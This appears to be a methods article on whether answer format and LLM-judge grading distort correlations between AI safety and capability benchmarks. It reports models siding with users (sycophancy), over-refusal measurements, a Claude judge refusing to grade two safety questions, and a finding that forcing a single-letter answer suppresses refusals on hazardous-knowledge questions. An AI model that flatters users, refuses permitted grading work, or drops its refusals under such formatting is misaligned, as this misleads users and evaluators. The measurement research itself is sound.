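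One check suggests that using graders from the same developer can add little to the correlation between two scores. Wang and colleagues compared two tests of compliance with harmful requests, both graded by OpenAI models, and found a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for capability. When they replaced one of the scores with a refusal rate judged by Google's Gemini, the correlation fell only to 0.67.

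The judge can also fail to return a usable verdict. Zhang excluded the 4.6% of verdicts that the program could not read. *SafeStart* (2026) counted unreadable verdicts as safe, but this made no practical difference because only one of the 213,816 verdicts from its main safety classifier was unreadable. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) found that their judge, a Claude model, refused to score answers to two of the six safety questions in a Portuguese version of the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It refused regardless of which model had written the answer, so the safety comparison between models stayed fair but used only four questions. The same refusals had gone unnoticed in eight earlier reports from the project.

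That benchmark also shows how a judge can affect capability scores. The same Claude model gives marks from 1 to 10 in nine categories, including maths, code and safety. If it gives higher marks to a certain style, a model that writes in that style could gain in all nine. A judge cannot affect an exam that a program marks by matching letters, and its preferences have less room to affect the score when it only compares a reply with a known correct answer.

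Judges are also sensitive to prompt wording outside safety. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges with two wordings of the same instruction and subtracted the disagreement that came from repeating the same wording. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, which covered factual accuracy, coherence, relevance and preference. The loss was largest for coherence, the only task in which the judges gave a rating from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between two options. Capability scores based on a judge's ratings are therefore probably more exposed to this effect than scores based on a simple check for correctness.

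## The same questions asked as multiple choice and as free text

Testing the third premise, that formatting has shared effects on safety and capability scores, requires changing the format of both kinds of test on the same models. David Gringras of Harvard University did this in *Safety Under Scaffolding* by asking the same questions with and without answer options.

### Five models and 220 questions

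Gringras prepared multiple-choice and free-text versions of 220 questions. Seventy test sycophancy. In these, a user might express a strong opinion before asking a question, and the model scores worse if it sides with the user. Another 60 questions come from BBQ, 50 from MMLU and 30 from TruthfulQA. The last ten ask for facts about AI models and serve as a control because they are unrelated to safety.

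Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2 answered every version in two set-ups. In one, the model simply answered. In the other, it answered the full question three times and then combined its answers. That makes 4,400 records (220 questions × 5 models × 2 formats × 2 set-ups). The set-up made almost no difference overall. With options, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 in both set-ups, and without options they gave 843 and 837. The table pools the two set-ups and gives the percentage of safe or correct answers:

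| Test | Multiple choice | Free text | Change (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

These figures come from the October 2026 version of the paper. An earlier account from early 2026, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gave a BBQ gap of 16.2 pp, with the free-text score already at 99.2% but the multiple-choice score at only 83.0%. The revision of about 11 points is larger than every gap in the table except sycophancy's.

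Unreadable answers can't explain the gaps. The program failed to extract an answer from only 10 of the 2,200 multiple-choice replies.

### Why safety rises while capability falls

A list of options helps a model that can recognise the right answer but not produce it. It also lets the model guess. If a model knows 76.2% of the answers (the free-text score on MMLU) and picks one of four options at random for the rest, it will score 82.2% in multiple choice. Guessing alone could therefore account for about 6 of the 9.2 points. The options can also reveal the answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often answer questions from popular benchmarks without seeing the question.

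On some safety tests, the multiple-choice options include tempting wrong answers. TruthfulQA's wrong options are popular misconceptions, and the sycophancy test offers the answer the user wants to hear. In free text, a model has to come up with the bad answer by itself. Gringras suggests both explanations but did not test them. He did check whether shorter replies could explain the higher free-text score on sycophancy, and found that sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies had almost exactly the same average length.

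BBQ fits this account less well. In 32 of its 60 questions, the passage doesn't contain the answer, so the model should say that it can't tell. Those questions produced only 21% of the gap. The rest came from the 28 questions whose answers are in the passage, where the models scored 91.1% with options and 99.3% without. It is odd that removing the options helped on such simple reading questions. The free-text grader may have accepted cautious replies that would have been wrong in multiple choice.

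Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B the 3,668 questions of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also asked each question eight or ten times as free text, without the options. In multiple choice, the models almost never refused, even on questions they refused most of the time in free text. They answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones they never refused.

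Epifantsev and colleagues then traced how each answer formed across the model's successive layers. In Llama's free-text replies, the probability of a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11. In multiple choice, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of a refusal stayed near zero. When they disabled the ten components that contributed most to choosing a letter, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a word that typically opens a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. The effect was small, and weaker in Qwen, but it suggests that picking a letter competes with refusing. The instruction to answer with a letter mattered more than the options.

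The format can change what a test measures. Some testers treat a low score on WMDP as a sign of safety. In multiple choice, that safety score is just an inverted knowledge score, so it will tend to correlate negatively with other knowledge tests. In free text, a knowledgeable model can also earn a good safety score by refusing to answer.

### Different graders for the two formats

Gringras used a program to extract the multiple-choice answers and an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, to grade the free text. Each gap in his table therefore reflects both a change in the models' answers and a change in the grading method. If the judge was too lenient, the safety gains are exaggerated and the loss on MMLU is understated.

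The fall in MMLU scores is evidence that the judge was not lenient on everything. But the judge had separate instructions for each benchmark, so it could have been lenient on sycophancy and strict on MMLU. The ten control questions are too few to settle this, since the 95% confidence interval for their gap runs from −16 to +15 percentage points. An audit of 30 free-text BBQ answers found no lenient verdicts, but the auditor was Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in the experiment.

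Part of the MMLU gap also comes from three faulty questions among the 50, which still referred to options that were no longer there. Without them, the advantage of multiple choice in the simpler set-up falls from 8.8 to 6.0 pp. Epifantsev and colleagues avoided this problem by rewording 830 of their questions, for example changing "Which of the following genes" to "What genes".

Extracting multiple-choice answers can also go wrong. Llama 4 often reasons at length before it answers. When Gringras took the last answer in each reply instead of the first, Llama 4's accuracy in one BBQ test rose from 76.7% to 93.0%. In a side experiment with commercial agent software, his program mistook the pronoun "I" for an option letter. Two products' scores differed by 48 points before he fixed the error and by 15 points afterward.

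The experiment on answer formats belongs to a larger study, in which Gringras also compared two ways of grading refusals. He had first used a keyword classifier, a program that looks for phrases typical of refusals, and later replaced it with the Gemini judge. The two agreed poorly on the same 11,622 replies, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). The keyword classifier would have changed four of his five exploratory findings:

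- It showed DeepSeek's refusals of borderline requests weakening by 14.2 pp, while the judge showed a change of 3.6 pp in the other direction.
- It found that 39.3% of intermediate steps leaked harmful information, while the judge found 4.4%.
- It showed one measure of agreement falling by 28.6 pp, while the judge showed no change.
- It sorted the models' safety behaviour into three distinct types, which the judge's labels only partly supported.

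The classifier tended to label long, explanatory refusals as partial compliance. The finding that held up was a fall in over-refusal, by 15.3 percentage points with keyword scoring and 13.7 with Gemini as the judge. Opus 4.6, used as a second judge, agreed with Gemini on about 95% of the labels in a sample, but two language models can share a bias, so this doesn't prove that either was right.

### Which models change the most

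When every model gets the same format, only differences between the models' gaps can change a correlation. Those differences are much larger on sycophancy than on BBQ:

| Model | Sycophancy, multiple choice | Sycophancy, free text | Change (pp) | Change on BBQ (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 | +2.9 | +9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1 | 75.0 | +32.9 | +4.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1 | 48.6 | +16.4 | +3.3 |
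| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1 | 53.6 | +31.4 | +4.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0 | 29.3 | +14.3 | +3.3 |

On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 ranks first when the questions are multiple choice, but Opus ranks first when they are free text. GPT-5.2 gains the least of any model from the switch to free text on sycophancy and the most on BBQ, so the format's effect on each model can differ even between two safety tests. On MMLU, every model loses between 7.0 and 11.0 percentage points, and chance alone could explain the differences between models.

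Five models are too few to show whether the models that gain most on sycophancy also lose least on MMLU. Either way, the effect on the correlation between the two tests would be small, because the interaction between model and format is large on sycophancy but almost absent on MMLU. With two formats, a model's interaction is half the difference between its own gap and the average gap. The sycophancy gaps have a standard deviation of 12.6 points, so the interaction's is about 6.3. On MMLU it can't be much more than 1 point. If the real differences between models have a standard deviation of 10 points on both tests and the interactions are perfectly correlated, the false correlation is only 6.3/√[(100 + 6.3²) × (100 + 1²)], or about 0.05.

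Other comparisons of capability tests differ on whether the format changes how models rank. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six chatbots answered 150 questions about the news with five options and again with none. Their accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70%, but their ranking stayed the same. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* reports that several models' rankings changed significantly in free text.

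Smaller open models may be less uniform. *FIN-bench-v2* (Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues, 2025) tested four models in Finnish, with and without the answer options listed in the prompt. Both versions compared the probabilities of the possible answers, so the models wrote no free text. Listing the options raised Gemma 3 27B's score on science questions from 0.57 to 0.70, but cut Poro 34B's score on analogies from 0.87 to 0.53. On a sentence-completion test, all four models did well without listed options and scored close to chance with them. Adding one solved example to the prompt fixed this for every model except Poro 34B.

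Sycophancy scores can also depend on smaller changes within one format. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes a test in which a user disputes the model's answer and asks for a concise reply. Moving that request without rewording it shifted Llama-3.1-8B's free-text result by 5.1 percentage points and Qwen3-4B's by 0.7 points in the other direction. In multiple choice, moving the request also had opposite effects on two models, although some of the individual effects were not statistically significant.

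### Fourteen models from 2023

An older experiment has enough models for a rough test of whether the effects are shared. In *Fake Alignment*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023) gave 14 chat models 100 science questions from ARC, along with safety questions on topics such as privacy and fairness, each as both multiple choice and free text. On average, removing the options raised the safety score from 51% to 95% and the ARC score from about 75% to 81%. Gringras's models, by contrast, did worse on MMLU without options.

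The team concluded that many models had memorised the style of a safe answer without understanding what makes it safe. But part of the safety gap comes from how the multiple-choice questions were scored. The team reordered the options several times and gave a point only if the model chose the safe one every time, so a model that always picks the first option would get zero, whatever it understands about safety.

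If the effects of the format were shared, models with a large gap on ARC would also tend to have a large gap on safety. The published scores give a correlation of 0.27 between the two gaps, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.70, so this is inconclusive. Each gap contains the errors of two scores, which makes a relationship hard to see. Correlating the scores themselves is more informative:

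| | Safety, multiple choice | Safety, free text |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, multiple choice | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| ARC, free text | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The multiple-choice safety score correlates at 0.92 with ARC in the same format, but at 0.64 with the same ARC questions in free text. The two versions of ARC correlate with each other at only 0.57. These models' scores were therefore more similar across a science test and a safety test in one format than across two formats of the same science test. A method effect produces this pattern, which supports the third premise more directly than anything in Gringras's data.

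There are other possible explanations. GPT-4 graded the free-text ARC answers, and any errors it made would lower the 0.64. The right-hand column is not very informative, because every model scored at least 85% on safety in free text. If there were no real difference, a gap as large as the one between 0.92 and 0.64 would occur about 4% of the time, according to a standard significance test. But the test assumes that the models are independent, and 11 of the 14 belong to five families. These models also had trouble with multiple choice that recent models mostly don't have.

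The format may even reverse the relationship between safety and capability. Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, turned BBQ passages into story openings that hide which of two people did what. Ten models continued the stories, and GPT-4 checked whether they had assigned the roles according to stereotype. A model's bias in the stories did not correlate positively with its bias in multiple choice. Within a model family, the stronger models tended to be less biased in multiple choice but more biased in the stories. In the Korean stories, the bias score rose from 0.13 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.21 for GPT-4-turbo and 0.25 for GPT-4o. But writing a story is a different task from answering a question, so the reversal isn't purely an effect of format.

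### A panel with mixed formats

The average gaps matter again once different models get different formats. Imagine a table of published scores in which half the models took both MMLU and the sycophancy test as multiple choice, and the other half took both as free text. Within each half, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points and the two tests are uncorrelated. With Gringras's average gaps, each half lies 9.8 points from the overall mean on sycophancy and 4.6 points from it on MMLU, in opposite directions. Across the whole table, the correlation is:

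r = −(9.8 × 4.6) / √[(100 + 9.8²) × (100 + 4.6²)] ≈ −0.29

A reader who didn't know about the formats would conclude that more capable models are more sycophantic. Even if the two scores correlated at 0.3 within each format, the table would show a correlation of about −0.10.

The sign of the correlation depends on which format each laboratory used for each test. If half the laboratories gave MMLU as multiple choice and the sycophancy test as free text, and the other half did the reverse, the same gaps would produce a correlation of +0.29.

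Even BBQ's smaller gap would produce a correlation of −0.28 with MMLU, because the five models' multiple-choice BBQ scores have a standard deviation of just 2.6 points. If the standard deviation were 10 points, the correlation would be only about −0.10.

### Options that disappeared on the way

Formats can also get mixed by accident. In his larger study, Gringras tested six models directly and through scaffolds, which are programs that organise a task into several calls to a model. One scaffold, map-reduce, has the model split a question into parts, answer each part in a separate call and combine the results. It lowered the average safety score by 7.3 percentage points.

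Gringras traced what each call received and found that the scaffold had dropped the answer options. Option markers appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step (some questions never had options), but in 0 of 150, 3 of 148 and 5 of 125 inputs to the calls that answered the parts. The final call still had the full question with its options, so its output looked like any other multiple-choice answer.

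He then put the options back into every call and ran 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions again. The table gives the number of safe or correct answers out of 200:

| Model | Asked directly | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
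| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options probably caused much of the loss in four of the five models. The estimated shares of the loss are imprecise (the 95% interval for Mistral runs from 35% to 90%). The new prompts also told the model to consider the options, and that instruction alone could have helped.

Losing the answer options inside a scaffold affects scores differently from asking a free-text question. BBQ and TruthfulQA scores rose when Gringras asked for free text, but fell under map-reduce, where the model still had to choose an option at the end. On sycophancy, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 pp and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 pp. The average over five models changed by only 0.4 pp, so a laboratory that checked only the average would have no reason to suspect that the scaffold had changed the test.

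## Whether benchmarks that share a format rank models alike

Gringras varied the format of the same questions but tested only five models. Large collections of benchmark scores cover many models and many tests, with each test in the format its developers chose. If formatting is a common cause of safety and capability scores, a safety test and a capability test should rank models more alike when they share a format than when they don't.

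### Two traits and two methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959) described how to make this comparison for psychological tests in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They argued that any test score reflects both a trait and the method of measuring it, so a high correlation between two tests could come from related traits or from a shared method. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to measure at least two traits with at least two methods each. The table of all the resulting correlations is the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

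In one of their examples, people answered questions about mechanical and electrical facts, some in words and some in pictures:

| | Mechanical, words | Electrical, words | Mechanical, pictures | Electrical, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, words | (0.89) | | | |
| Electrical, words | 0.63 | (0.71) | | |
| Mechanical, pictures | 0.61 | 0.45 | (0.82) | |
| Electrical, pictures | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.64 | (0.67) |

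The matrix contains four kinds of correlation:

- Same trait, same method: the figures in brackets. These are reliabilities, which show how consistently a test measures whatever it measures.
- Same trait, different methods: 0.61 and 0.51.
- Different traits, same method: 0.63 and 0.64.
- Different traits, different methods: 0.49 and 0.45.

Tests have convergent validity if those that measure the same trait by different methods agree, and discriminant validity if those that measure different traits do not agree too closely. At a minimum, the correlations between tests of the same trait by different methods (0.61 and 0.51) should be higher than those between tests that differ in both trait and method (0.49 and 0.45), and they are. Ideally they would also be higher than the correlations between tests of different traits by the same method (0.63 and 0.64), but they aren't. People's ranking on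 the verbal test of mechanical facts was slightly closer to their ranking on the verbal test of electrical facts than to their ranking on the picture test of the same mechanical facts.

Comparing the last two kinds of correlation can reveal a method effect, because both relate mechanical to electrical knowledge and they differ only in whether the tests share a method. The average correlation is about 0.64 with a shared method and 0.47 without one, so sharing a method adds about 0.17. The comparison assumes that all the tests are about equally reliable.

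Even the 0.47 correlation may be partly due to method. Campbell and Fiske noted that it could reflect general competence, but also the multiple-choice layout and answer sheets that the verbal and pictorial tests shared. The matrix cannot isolate the effect of these shared features, because it can only show the effect of a method that varies between tests.

A grader can also produce a method effect. In another of their examples, peers rated 166 people on intelligence and effort, and the two ratings correlated at 0.66, while objective measures of the same traits correlated at only 0.10. A peer who thinks well of somebody tends to give high marks for everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. An LLM judge that grades both a safety test and a capability test could show the same effect.

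In the comparison of 14 models from 2023, each model took a science test and a safety test, both in two formats. The results form a matrix of this kind, but without the reliabilities. The average correlation between science and safety was 0.64 within a format and 0.47 across formats. Few other studies of language models fill in the whole matrix. Sakhawat and colleagues use such a matrix to classify ways of measuring a model's behaviour, but they don't report correlations, and they exclude arithmetic, formal logic and code.

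### Fifty-six benchmarks in the formats they came with

The largest study of this question is by Desai and colleagues, who applied the logic of the matrix to 56 benchmarks. Their 53 models come from 31 families, and the open ones range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They gave each benchmark an "assigned concept", such as reasoning, refusal or bias, based on what its developers said it measures. Seventeen benchmarks cover four capability concepts, and 39 cover seven safety concepts.

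They then dropped eight benchmarks. On four of them, the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the score range, which was too small a gap to rank the models. The other four had formatting problems. For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they computed the Spearman correlation between their model rankings.

Capability benchmarks for the same concept correlated strongly with each other. However, excluding summarisation, capability benchmarks for different concepts correlated just as strongly on average. Safety benchmarks for the same concept correlated poorly, with an average correlation 0.29 lower than that of capability benchmarks for the same concept.

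Some bias benchmarks give separate scores for gender and race. Two scores from the same benchmark for different groups correlated more strongly, by 0.72 on average, than two scores from different benchmarks for the same group. This looks like a very large method effect, but scores from one benchmark share a task and a definition of bias as well as a format, and a model that treats men and women alike on that task may well treat racial groups alike too.

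To study format more directly, Desai and colleagues sorted the benchmarks into three classes: multiple choice, free text that a program compares with the correct answer, and free text that an LLM judge grades. They restricted this analysis to reasoning, comprehension and refusal, which each have benchmarks in more than one format. The eight reasoning, two comprehension and ten refusal benchmarks make 190 pairs.

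### The partial Mantel test

Each pair of benchmarks has two labels, one for whether the two share a concept and one for whether they share a format. These five pairs are examples. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, LSAT comes from the American law-school entrance exam, and SG-Bench is a safety benchmark with a multiple-choice part.

| Pair | Same concept? | Same format, three classes? | Same format, judge or no judge? |
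|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and MATH | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GSM8K and LSAT | Yes | No | Yes |
| SG-Bench (multiple choice) and LSAT | No | Yes | Yes |
| SG-Bench (multiple choice) and HarmBench | Yes | No | No |
| GSM8K and HarmBench | No | No | No |

A regression then predicts the correlation between the two rankings from the two labels:

correlation = constant + b(concept) × same concept + b(format) × same format + error

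If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, b(format) is the predicted increase in the correlation when two benchmarks share a format, with the concept label held constant.

Each benchmark appears in 19 of the 190 correlations, so one unusual benchmark can affect many pairs. An ordinary significance test would treat the correlations as independent. A Mantel test accounts for the dependence by keeping the table of correlations fixed, randomly reassigning the labels to the benchmarks, and rerunning the regression, many times over. The p-value is the share of these reassignments that give a coefficient at least as large as the real one. The test is "partial" because the regression includes both labels, so each label's coefficient is adjusted for the other label.

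| Format classes | Coefficient for format | Coefficient for concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, program-matched free text, LLM judge | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| LLM judge, everything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

With three classes, the coefficients for concept and format are both positive and statistically significant, and the format coefficient is twice as large. With two classes, concept no longer predicts greater similarity, and the format coefficient nearly doubles.

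Desai and colleagues classed SG-Bench's multiple-choice part as a refusal benchmark, but when they grouped benchmarks by how similarly they ranked models, it fell among the other multiple-choice tests, not the free-text refusal tests. Multiple-choice tests did not separate cleanly from free-text tests scored by program matching. The main division was between benchmarks with an LLM judge and those without one, so the scoring method seems to matter more here than the layout of the question.

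### Format and concept are nearly the same label

The trouble with this result is that nine of the ten refusal benchmarks use an LLM judge and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks does. In the analysis with two classes, "LLM judge" therefore means almost the same as "refusal". Counting the pairs shows how little the data can separate the two:

| | Same format | Different format |
|---|---|---|
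| Same concept | 65 | 9 |
| Different concept | 26 | 90 |

In 155 of the 190 pairs, the benchmarks share both format and concept or neither, so these pairs cannot show whether format or concept matters. SG-Bench's multiple-choice part is in all nine pairs with the same concept and different formats, and in ten of the 26 pairs with different concepts and the same format. The other 16 each combine a reasoning test with a comprehension test, and the study found that capability concepts such as these are hard to tell apart.

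The same coefficients could arise without any formatting effect. Suppose that the nine judged refusal tests measure caution and the other 11 tests measure ability. SG-Bench's multiple-choice part would be in the ability group because picking the right option takes some understanding. Tests would then correlate strongly within each group and weakly across the groups, and the regression would attribute the whole difference to format rather than concept. Shuffling can't rule out this explanation, since it only shows that the pattern is unlikely to be random.

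This account of SG-Bench is plausible. The prompt tells the model to reply only with "Option A" or "Option B", and a program checks the reply. A model that declines to choose matches neither option, so it can't pass this "refusal" test by refusing. Having to pick a letter suppressed refusals in Epifantsev and colleagues' experiment, so SG-Bench's format probably changed the behaviour itself as well as how it was recorded.

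Campbell and Fiske warned that the effect of a shared method can be mistaken for a relationship between traits. With benchmarks, a difference between traits can also be mistaken for a difference between methods. Desai and colleagues used the benchmarks' existing formats, so they could not separate the two. That would require assigning the formats, for instance by having an LLM judge grade a reasoning test.

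The format classes also differ in token limits and system prompts. Models could write up to five tokens on multiple-choice tests, ten on most short-answer tests and 200 on refusal tests. Nearly all the tests with fixed answers had a system prompt that required a short reply, while the judged refusal tests had no system prompt. The coefficient of 0.526 could reflect any of these differences as well as the use of a judge.

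Desai and colleagues checked whether their result depended on their default judge, Qwen3-30B, by using Llama-3.3-70B to regrade the same replies on four of the refusal benchmarks. The difference between the format and concept coefficients stayed at 0.58, so the result doesn't depend on Qwen3-30B's quirks. However, the two judges may share some biases, and the remaining judged benchmarks were graded only once.

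They also split the models by release date. The difference between the coefficients was 0.43 for the 27 models from before October 2024 and 0.84 for the 26 later ones, so old, weak models don't explain the pattern. The result also fits poorly with the idea that sensitivity to formatting causes the pattern, because newer models seem to be less sensitive, at least among the large commercial ones. A simpler explanation is that caution and ability have become more distinct as developers have made different choices about what their models should refuse.

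Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove general ability from the scores either. A model that is good at most things will rank high on most of the tests that don't use a judge, so those tests would rank models similarly even if each had a different format.

The choice of concepts also favours format. The analysis left out over-refusal benchmarks, which use LLM judges too. Their rankings correlate with those of the refusal benchmarks at −0.42 on average, even though higher scores are better on both. Including the three over-refusal benchmarks would have added 27 pairs that share the judged format and mostly rank models in opposite orders, and this would probably have lowered the format coefficient considerably. (A judge could contribute to the negative correlation, though. If it mistakes one model's cautious answers for refusals, that model's refusal score rises and its over-refusal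 score falls.)

### Four benchmarks removed for formatting problems

These problems probably exaggerate the role of format, but removing four format-sensitive benchmarks may hide part of it. Fourteen of the benchmarks also appear in HELM, Stanford's harness, with published results for three of the models. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with HELM's and dropped four free-text benchmarks on which the two rankings differed. The average Spearman correlation with HELM was 0.25 for those four and 0.74 for the other ten.

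The cause was mostly the answer format. HELM puts solved examples in the prompt, but Desai and colleagues did not. On Dyck, a test of matching brackets, Llama-2-70B wrote nothing the program could score. On bAbI, a test of simple reasoning, the system prompt required a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers such as "west north", and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

The figures of 0.25 and 0.74 are less informative than they look. With three models and no ties, a Spearman correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Part of the gap also comes from the selection itself, because the four were dropped for disagreeing with HELM. The free-text benchmarks that passed this check agreed with HELM almost perfectly, which implies an average of only about 0.6 for the six multiple-choice benchmarks. The models also differed slightly, since HELM ran the base versions of the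 Llama models and Desai and colleagues ran the chat versions.

Desai and colleagues took other steps that removed formatting effects. If a reply was unreadable but seemed likely to reach an answer with more space, they reran the question, until less than 10% of that model's replies to the benchmark were unreadable. They discarded a model's score on a benchmark if more than 75% of its replies stayed unreadable. The system prompts also helped. In a trial with a small Phi model, adding one raised the share of readable replies to one classification test from almost none to nearly all.

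This is good practice for measuring ability, but it removes unreadable answers, which are the best-documented way that formatting affects both safety and capability scores. Formatting could therefore have a larger shared effect on rankings from less careful testers than on these.

### Pairs of one safety and one capability test

The Mantel coefficients come from all 190 pairs, including pairs of two refusal tests and pairs of two reasoning tests. Only 100 of the pairs combine a refusal test with a reasoning or comprehension test. In 90 of these, an LLM judge scores the refusal test but not the other test. The other ten all involve SG-Bench's multiple-choice part. No capability test has a judge, so the study can't show how much a shared judge adds to the correlation between safety and capability.

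Desai and colleagues report two of the ten SG-Bench correlations: 0.50 with LSAT, which is multiple choice, and 0.51 with a synthetic reasoning test, which asks for a short written answer. The correlations are nearly equal despite the different formats, which counts against the multiple-choice layout as the explanation. But both tests require a short reply that a program can match, so a model's ability to follow that kind of instruction could still affect its scores on all three benchmarks.

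They also predicted the models' individual answers, once with a single ability score per model for both tests and once with a separate score for each test. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. Separate scores raised the AUC by 0.012 on average for two capability benchmarks, but by 0.030 for SG-Bench with LSAT and 0.035 for SG-Bench with synthetic reasoning. The tests rank models somewhat alike, but the answers to individual questions suggest that the tests measure different things. Either a shared formatting effect or two abilities that are only partly related could explain both results.

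Whether 0.50 is suspiciously high depends on the correlation one expected, and researchers have not agreed on how strongly choosing safe options should correlate with legal reasoning. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that researchers should state how abilities relate to one another before they build tests for them.

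The safety benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour offer a broader check, because none of them uses an LLM judge. If format matters, they should resemble capability benchmarks more than the judged safety tests do. On average, they correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts, but the difference is only 0.04 (ignoring the signs of the correlations). The difference is larger for BBQ, whose accuracy score has a correlation 0.15 stronger with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ shares the multiple-choice format with several reasoning tests, but its questions also require careful reading, so content could explain the difference equally well.

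A separate analysis also suggests that content matters. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, analyzed the answers of 100 open models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The method found two main dimensions without using information about what each benchmark was meant to measure, and Ai2 named them general reasoning and safety. BBQ scores correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and −0.06 with safety. WMDP scores, which are higher for models with less hazardous knowledge, correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning. Both tests are multiple choice. The free-text tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) mostly correlated with the safety dimension, at 0.84 to 0.91 in absolute value.

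Format would predict this division too, but two results don't fit that explanation. MATH and the instruction-following test IFEval require written answers, yet they correlate with general reasoning at 0.70 and 0.72. WildJailbreak uses free text throughout, yet its harmful prompts group with the safety dimension while its 250 harmless ones lean towards general reasoning, so the content of the prompts separates them. All of Ai2's models date from March 2025 or earlier.

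Scoring methods may still divide safety tests from one another. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for common factors in eight safety benchmarks. They used 134 models and scored each benchmark in the way its developers prescribed. Three factors explained 77% of the variation between models:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | LLM judge |
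| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity model, trained classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Search for set phrases |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the factors after the content of the tests, but the groups match the scoring methods at least as well as they match the content. AdvBench, Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench all check whether a model refuses harmful requests, yet neither of the first two is in HarmBench's group. AdvBench is grouped with the only other benchmark scored by searching for set phrases. If the eight benchmarks were split at random into one group of four and two groups of two, the chance of an exact match with the scoring methods would be 1 in 210.

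That figure overstates the evidence because it treats a similarity model and a classifier as one method, which is an easy choice to make after seeing how the benchmarks group. One of the statistical criteria also supported only two factors. The contextual-harm factor correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65, so AdvBench still has much in common with the other refusal tests. Grading the existing AdvBench replies with an LLM judge would show whether AdvBench then groups with HarmBench.

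## Other explanations for the link between safety and capability

Benchmarks that share a format often share content as well, so a correlation between their scores can have several explanations. The fourth premise is that shared formatting effects are large compared with the real differences between models. One way to test this premise is to look for patterns that would be expected under another explanation but not if shared formatting caused the correlation.

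### What Ren and colleagues measured

Ren and colleagues were the first to measure these correlations on a large scale. They defined a model's capability score as the first principal component of its results on twelve benchmarks. Among the 26 chat models, scores ranged from −7.56 for Qwen1.5-0.5B to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

They correlated each safety benchmark with this score and also with training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training a model, which they knew or could estimate for 21 of the 26. Higher scores are safer on every benchmark in the table:

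| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 | −0.15 |
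| BBQ (answer not in the passage) | Avoiding social bias | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not siding with the user | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 | −0.91 |

About half of the safety benchmarks tested correlated highly with capability. Most of the tests ran in EleutherAI's harness with the same set-up for every model, so formatting could affect these correlations mainly by changing some models' scores more than others'.

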